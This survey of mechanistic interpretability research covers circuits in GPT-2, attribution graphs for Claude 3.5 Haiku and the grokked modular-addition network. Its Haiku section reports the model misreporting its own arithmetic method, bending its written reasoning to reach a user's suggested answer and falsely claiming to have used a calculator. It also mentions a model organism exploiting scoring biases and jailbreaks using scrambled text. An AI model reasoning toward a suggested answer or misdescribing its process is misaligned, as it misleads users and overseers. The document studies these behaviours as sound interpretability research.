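More than one circuit may pass the same test on the same inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this most clearly, because Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

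The researchers found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, about 536 different assignments of logic gates to neurons fitted each subnetwork. Larger networks had many more possible explanations, and training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. A language model is much larger but also has far more to learn, so the results do not show how serious the problem is in practice.

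Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that solves the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Across 20 searches, the circuits had only 11 connections in common.

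Chen and colleagues argue that these are alternative mechanisms already active in the normal model, rather than backups that start working after damage. Their own control gives some reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit from the model left 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, but accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance. Either the few shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when nearly everything else is switched off. In the latter case, the second circuit would show what parts of the model can do in isolation rather than what they normally do.

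The smallest circuit they found makes this worry more concrete. Its three connections run from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, and it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is one of the negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of the right name. Nothing in the circuit directs this head's attention to particular words, so it probably attends to all of them about equally. It would then lower the logit of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once, leaving "Mary" ahead. The circuit would thus solve most of the sentences by a different method from the one Wang and colleagues described.

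A circuit can be useful even if it is not the only one that explains a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts behaviour or lets someone control it. But a safety team that monitors or disables one circuit cannot conclude that no other circuit produces the same behaviour.

### Equivalence at a higher level

Two circuits with different parts could carry out the same procedure, so the exact heads matter less to a description of the procedure. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-2 medium has all the component types in GPT-2 small's name circuit, with minor differences. It also found that part of the circuit does a more general job, copying an item from a list of options.

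Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models use the same procedure without first working out what it is. They treat two models as equivalent if any network that implements one model's procedure also implements the other's. To approximate this criterion, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the procedure unchanged. They check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other model. A score near 1 means this comparison cannot distinguish the two models, and a score near 0 means it nearly always can.

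They first tried the method on networks whose procedures they had written to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting procedure scored 0.01. On the name task, pairs of models within the GPT-2 family averaged 0.73, and pairs within Pythia, another family of language models, averaged 0.92. Pairs with one model from each family averaged 0.13, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

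If this works reliably, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to decide which components they could safely alter, so a wrong circuit could affect the result. Their experiment also compares whole models, not alternative circuits inside one model, so it doesn't settle whether the circuits Chen and colleagues found are equivalent. The three-connection circuit probably isn't equivalent to the original.

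### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted text equally well.

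One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has only 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and 9 connections. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

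A circuit for nested lists estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens would give only 0.05. From this, the researchers predicted that long lists would make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

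The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type of mark. This is a preliminary result on a four-layer model. For existing large models, researchers mostly use other methods, such as attribution graphs, which trace connections between features.

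Small circuits can also be misleading. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) largely replicated the reduction in size, then used the same search on a nonsense task, in which a male name had to be followed by "is" and a female name by "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task took more nodes, but the model had no reason to learn that task at all.

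In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this and almost always failed when both people had the same gender. The complete model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

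These experiments set unused activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may produce more faithful circuits. They also checked that removing their circuits severely damaged performance, but they accept that neither this check nor their ablation fully establishes faithfulness. A stricter test, suggested in a comment on the replication, would remove many subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts, including subsets chosen to make the circuit fail. A circuit that works only when everything else is absent would be much less likely to pass this test.

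## Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit in GPT-2 small by patching one head after another on sentences built from templates. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that works from a single prompt instead of templates. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are mostly features and whose connections show how strongly each feature raised or lowered later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build these graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

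### A replacement for the MLPs

MLPs make it hard to follow features from layer to layer, because their nonlinear functions obscure which input caused which output. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it, so it doesn't solve this problem. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Each of its features therefore connects a pattern in the input to a vector in the output.

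Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

predicted MLP output at layer l = D_1→l a_1 + D_2→l a_2 + … + D_l→l a_l

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k lists the strengths of that layer's features, and E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

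This cross-layer design shortens the graph because models often repeat a concept from layer to layer. On an analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. But if the model really uses such a chain, the shorter graph hides it.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model whose errors build up from layer to layer. To correct it for each prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's predictions. They also freeze the attention patterns (the heads' weights on different positions) and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. This match doesn't show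 that the transcoder is accurate, because the error nodes would guarantee it even for a bad transcoder.

### Computing, pruning and grouping

With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

contribution = strength of s × weight from s to t

where the weight adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For example, suppose a feature for Texas contributes 6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", a feature for capitals contributes 2, and an error node contributes 1. The total input is 9, so two-thirds of it comes from Texas and one-ninth has no explanation.

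Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between nodes. A pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the answer along all paths and keeps the most influential ones. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers label the features and group those that play the same role on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough for all their cases, so the simple diagrams in their papers depend on human judgment.

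A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers strengthened or suppressed a group of features in Haiku itself and checked whether the effects matched the graph. They finalized the labels and groups before measuring these effects.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

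The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote saying the name of a capital. These two groups together activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", bypassing Texas.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

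They then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas features play a causal role, because Haiku would still have said "Austin" if the direct route had determined the answer. Some swaps needed stronger activation, particularly when the new place was not a US state.

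The swap resembles the one that changed "spider" to "ant" with the Jacobian lens. The graph also describes which features activated the intermediate concept and which ones it activated. Part of that description is harder to verify because the intervention holds earlier activations fixed. Some effects on features therefore match the graph automatically, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

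### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after the first line. There, features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose a suitable rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

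When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it, because the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like". In a test on 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the added word 70% of the time.

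*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen later used to define planning. A model must represent a future word before writing it, and this representation must help cause the model to write it. The "rabbit" example meets both conditions. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned ahead in the other poems, or the transcoder may have lacked the necessary features.

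### Reasoning that misreports its own method

Attribution graphs can also show that a model's explanation of its reasoning is wrong. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In the graph, however, one path produces a rough estimate of 92, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

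Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing those for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the account is not exact. Haiku's false explanation probably imitates how people describe addition.

In a more worrying case, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, although it cannot compute this cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand as 4. Haiku's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4, but the true value is about 0.76. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 in the next step of the calculation. Haiku had divided the user's answer by 5 and presented the result as the cosine.

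Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In a similar problem using the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

A tester without access to the model's internals could have shown that Haiku's answer depended on the suggested answer by changing the suggestion. The graph also shows the specific calculation Haiku used to make its reasoning fit the suggestion. However, the researchers built the example with a clear idea of what they would find, so it doesn't show that an auditor could discover unexpected dishonesty this way.

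A computation's absence from the graph is also weak evidence that it did not happen. When the prompt did not suggest an answer, Haiku sometimes claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out one that their method had missed.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. Even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

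Without corrections for each prompt, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the test model, so the 50% figure may be too optimistic for Haiku.

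The correction for each prompt doesn't ensure that the local replacement model works in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in both models. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Short connections in a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains.

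Because attention is frozen, a graph also cannot show why a head attended to a position, only what information it moved from there. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features that respond to tokens after "(b)", but did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. For the sentence about Mary and John, a graph like this would show that GPT-2 copied "Mary", but would miss the main point of the circuit, which is how the repeated name steered attention away from "John".

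Error nodes can hide the explanation too. In one test, a request for password-stealing software had scrambled letters and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal. This limit matters for safety because jailbreaks often use unusual text like this.

Graphs normally include only active features, although a feature can matter because it is inactive. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain an invented answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with the same question about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku invented a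 sport for him.

Understanding a graph usually took one to two hours, and experiments to confirm the interpretation could take longer. Each graph explains one output token, so analysing every token in a 500-token answer separately would take 500 to 1,000 hours at that rate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that AI assistance may be necessary to study the long reasoning of modern models.

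Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about using graphs in safety audits, but they warn that the current method would probably miss important computations. They think an audit that finds no problem should only slightly reduce concern that a model is dangerous.

### Why one graph does not describe a general mechanism

A graph's error nodes and attention patterns come from a single run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds graphs the same way, explains that the corrected model behaves identically to the original only on the given input. If a new prompt changes where the heads attend, the connections between features may change too.

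The features also vary between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Different graphs may therefore show different features with the same function. Pruning can exaggerate the difference. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of 27 features in the shared part of the circuit were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

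Researchers have to test many prompts to establish a general pattern. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the model organism that secretly exploited supposed scoring biases. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short chats, but in only one of the same 100 texts without chat formatting. This suggests that training had attached the concept to the model's role as an assistant.

A graph of one biased answer from the same model would not explain the others. The model often added an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written, and suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of it doing so from about 48% to 12%. When it recommended chocolate for soup, however, most of the support for "chocolate" came through paths that bypassed those features. Suppressing the features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the answer depended on both kinds of path.

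Researchers can also study the transcoder's weights, which do not depend on the prompt. In Haiku, features for specific dangers feed into more general features for harmful requests, which promote refusal. Lindsey and colleagues checked this on 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. Other weights are often hard to interpret because many connect features that are never active together. Filtering the weights by how often features are active together helps, but it can remove connections through which one feature prevents another from activating.

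### Circuits made of neurons

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that builds attribution graphs for open-weight models and a website for exploring the graphs. Researchers outside Anthropic have since tested whether the method needs transcoders.

Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question through individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They froze attention and normalisation as before, but also treated each neuron's nonlinear function as a fixed multiplier for that prompt. They had no reconstruction errors because they used the model's own neurons. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku.

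The researchers selected these neurons by hand, so the match with Haiku is weaker evidence than the steering results. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The two-step process is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder.

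In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. In the late layers of several open models, these features account for more than half of all feature activity. They are also the ones that recur reliably when researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start.

Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoders as building blocks for a replacement model. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski added a small trained correction to the output of the strongest neurons, neurons reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Transcoders also had features for specific two-word phrases, which single neurons in ordinary models almost never represented cleanly. Neurons may therefore be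 enough for much of the computation in late layers, while transcoders remain useful for very specific concepts.

### Attention and graphs that cover many prompts

In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding these explanations to attribution graphs. Attention depends on matches between queries and keys, so explaining a pattern requires looking at pairs of features. With 235 active features per token, the average for Haiku's transcoder, one head could involve up to about 55,000 pairs for two positions.

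*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes how further training can reduce this complexity by setting most attention connections to zero. Accounting for 90% of the attention effects behind connections in a graph took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the resulting model than in an ordinary GPT-2. As with weight-sparse models, the modified model is easier to study, but this doesn't explain the original.

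*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labour and combines results from different prompts. It measures which input tokens activate each neuron and which outputs the neuron promotes, then groups neurons that play similar roles across a set of prompts. One language model describes each group, and another uses the description to predict the group's inputs and effects. On the capitals questions, effects predicted from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real ones, compared with 0.65 for effects predicted from human descriptions. For inputs, automatic and human descriptions did about equally well. The system also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that made Llama give harmful medical advice.

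A group that plays the same role across many questions is better evidence of a general mechanism than a single graph. But this evidence covers only the kinds of question tested, and the method still treats attention patterns as fixed.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method that costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They gave a language model descriptions of the features in each graph and asked it to group them. It found the intermediate place in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. They then annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia passages and had another model select ten for human review, two of which were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the traced model had written anything about water, and it then named a river. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too vague to describe the known mechanism.

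Graphs can also explain why a linear probe gives a high score. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces connections back from the probe's score instead of from an output token. With a deception probe, this could help an investigator tell whether the score came from features related to lying or only from the wording of the prompt.

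## The algorithm of a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113

An algorithm-level explanation has to cover every input, whereas an attribution graph explains one answer from one run of a model. Researchers have come closest to explaining every input with small networks trained on a single mathematical task. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses the best-known example, a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113.

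Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113. For example, 100 plus 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the questions held out of training, as if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-out questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden late generalisation grokking.

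### Addition as rotation

The trained network represents each number as an angle. At a frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle *k* times. Adding the angles for *a* and *b* gives the angle for *a* + *b*. Numbers that differ by 113 have the same angle, so the network never has to subtract 113. According to Nanda and colleagues, it works in three steps:

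1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113) for a few frequencies *k*, and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values with trigonometric identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The output weights compare the result with the angle of every possible answer *c*:

score of *c* = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

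A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero, so the right answer gets 1 from every frequency. The network the researchers studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the idealised scores of four possible answers to 100 + 50.

| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
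| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, the angles for 100 and 50 are about 140° and 70°, which add up to 210°, the angle for 37. But the angle for 45 is 207°, so this frequency alone can hardly separate 37 from 45. Frequency 35 separates them easily. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 53 and 21, still score 2.41 lower than the right answer.

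The scores depend only on the distance between *c* and the right answer, so the same gap appears in all 12,769 questions. The real network gives the frequencies different weights, but any positive weights would still give the right answer the highest score, because no wrong answer gets a full 1 from any frequency.

### Four lines of evidence

This calculation proves that the algorithm works, but not that the network uses it. As evidence that the network does, Nanda and colleagues first point out that the embeddings, attention weights, neuron activations and output scores all rise and fall periodically as the input numbers increase. The embedding had large components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those.

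The second line of evidence concerns the weights that connect the MLP's neurons to the output. These weights are almost exactly a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The cosines and sines of the summed angles explain 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along these directions.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in each neuron's activation.

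The last line of evidence is the strongest because it comes from interventions. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the values from their formulas left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously harmed performance. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. This improvement has little practical importance because the loss was already tiny, but it shows that the network's performance did not depend on the parts the explanation leaves out. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network perform worse than random guessing.

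### A gradual cause of sudden generalisation

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could follow its development during training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. The rotation algorithm then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while performance on unseen questions barely changed. In the last phase, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen questions jumped.

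A behavioural test at pass 9,000 would therefore have missed an ability that had already largely formed inside the network. But these measurements couldn't have predicted when the jump would come, and they rely on frequencies that the researchers identified in the finished network.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from in a simpler network without attention. Each neuron starts with several frequencies, and the one that is initially strongest and best aligned outgrows the others. Each trained neuron gives a noisy signal, but neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel as in a majority vote. Most of the mathematical analysis replaces the usual ReLU function with squaring, which is easier to analyse.

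### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks may solve the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm described above the "clock". When they held the attention weights constant, the heads could no longer help multiply cosines and sines, and the network used another method, which they called the "pizza".

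The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/59, the midpoint is

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The line from the centre through this point depends only on *a* + *b*, so the network can recover the sum from it. But the point's distance from the centre depends on *a* − *b*, which adds a factor to the score:

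clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by restricting the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network answered only 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle but 91.4% with three, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers varied the mix of constant and learned attention, they found a sharp switch between the two algorithms. Only about a third of their successful one-layer transformers represented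 numbers as circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* suggests that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they seemed, because both are versions of a procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split like this, but a network can use approximate groups. In the example above, frequency 14 puts 37 in a group with 29 and 45, and frequency 35 rules those two out. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

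Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined hundreds of networks, as well as one that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. In that network too, the inputs to the neurons had the shape the pizza algorithm predicts.

If they are right, much of the original explanation still holds, because both algorithms end by comparing cosines of the sum. The dispute is about how the network gets from the two numbers to those cosines. Four lines of evidence did not settle this question, even for one of the most closely studied networks. The difference would matter to someone looking for likely errors, since only the pizza algorithm predicts weak scores for numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

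### From an explanation to a proof

An explanation that covers every input can also support a mathematical proof about the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks, each with one attention head and no MLP, to an average accuracy of 99.92%.

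The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the integer just below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. If the input is 50, 49, 20 and 3, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so the network outputs 50.

The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy, but every extra number in the input would multiply the cases by 64. A shorter proof uses the network's structure. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them, so the proof has far fewer cases to check. An even shorter proof relies on small numbers getting little attention. It assumes the most harmful small number is present instead of checking each one.

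| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs require much less computation, but they guarantee less. The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy allows errors on up to about 790,000 inputs, although the average network makes only about 13,000. It does identify groups of inputs on which errors are impossible.

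Much of the lost accuracy comes from parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. Ordinary ablation sets these parts to zero or an average, but a proof has to use the values that would do the most harm, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each shift a score up or down by 0.01. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.1. But unless the proof can rule out all the shifts going in the same direction, it has to allow for a total of 1.

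This problem gets worse when errors pass through several stages. The matrix that determines attention in these networks is very simple, with one component about 620 times as large as the next. But it is the product of several other matrices. When the researchers simplified each of those separately and assumed the worst about how the resulting errors combined, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why random errors don't build up across layers.

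Researchers can also use proofs to grade explanations, because a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this test to networks trained on a generalisation of modular addition. Its explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did, which suggests that the earlier ones were incomplete.

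The original accounts of modular addition had a gap of this kind. They described what went into the MLP and what came out, but established the connection by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step in networks that use the pizza algorithm. Each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and adding up the rectangles approximates an integral:

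∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The integral runs over all phases φ from −π to π, and each neuron supplies one phase. The right-hand side is the clock score, apart from a constant. Yip and colleagues could therefore treat the MLP's error as the error of a numerical integration and bound it from the weights, without running the model on every pair of numbers.

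### Extracting whole algorithms in 2026

Researchers have since extended this approach to other tasks. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use all frequencies at once, which made them look much harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5, so multiplying the numbers only requires adding the exponents. Arranging the numbers by exponent shows that the networks use a few clean frequencies. Researchers may therefore miss a network's simple algorithm because they are describing it in the wrong terms. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the patterns that He and colleagues found in networks that add several numbers at once, each with its own modulus.

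Other methods aim to produce a readable program automatically. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small transformers into RASP, a programming language built around the operations transformers can perform. Transformers that worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on often contained simple programs. Each had learned only one artificial task, and the paper leaves open whether language models contain similar programs for parts of their work. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a transformer that researchers designed, like the weight-sparse ones, to be easier to interpret.

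Formal verification of larger models still covers only narrow claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The researchers first had to remove the model's normalisation and replace some attention heads with written programs, and the result applies to 1,280 specified prompts. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues start from an observation about attention on one input and prove that it holds for all sufficiently small changes to that input. Neither result covers very different inputs.

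### Arithmetic in language models

Language models may use something like the clock algorithm too. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line that tracks the number's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add *a* and *b* by combining the helices for the two numbers into the helix for the answer. Interventions showed that these representations strongly affect the models' addition and subtraction.

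*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes instead that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a simple rule about the range or digits of the result. One neuron, for instance, raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classified it as a detector of results between 4 and 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for 36 + 59, which combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, also resembles a set of heuristics.

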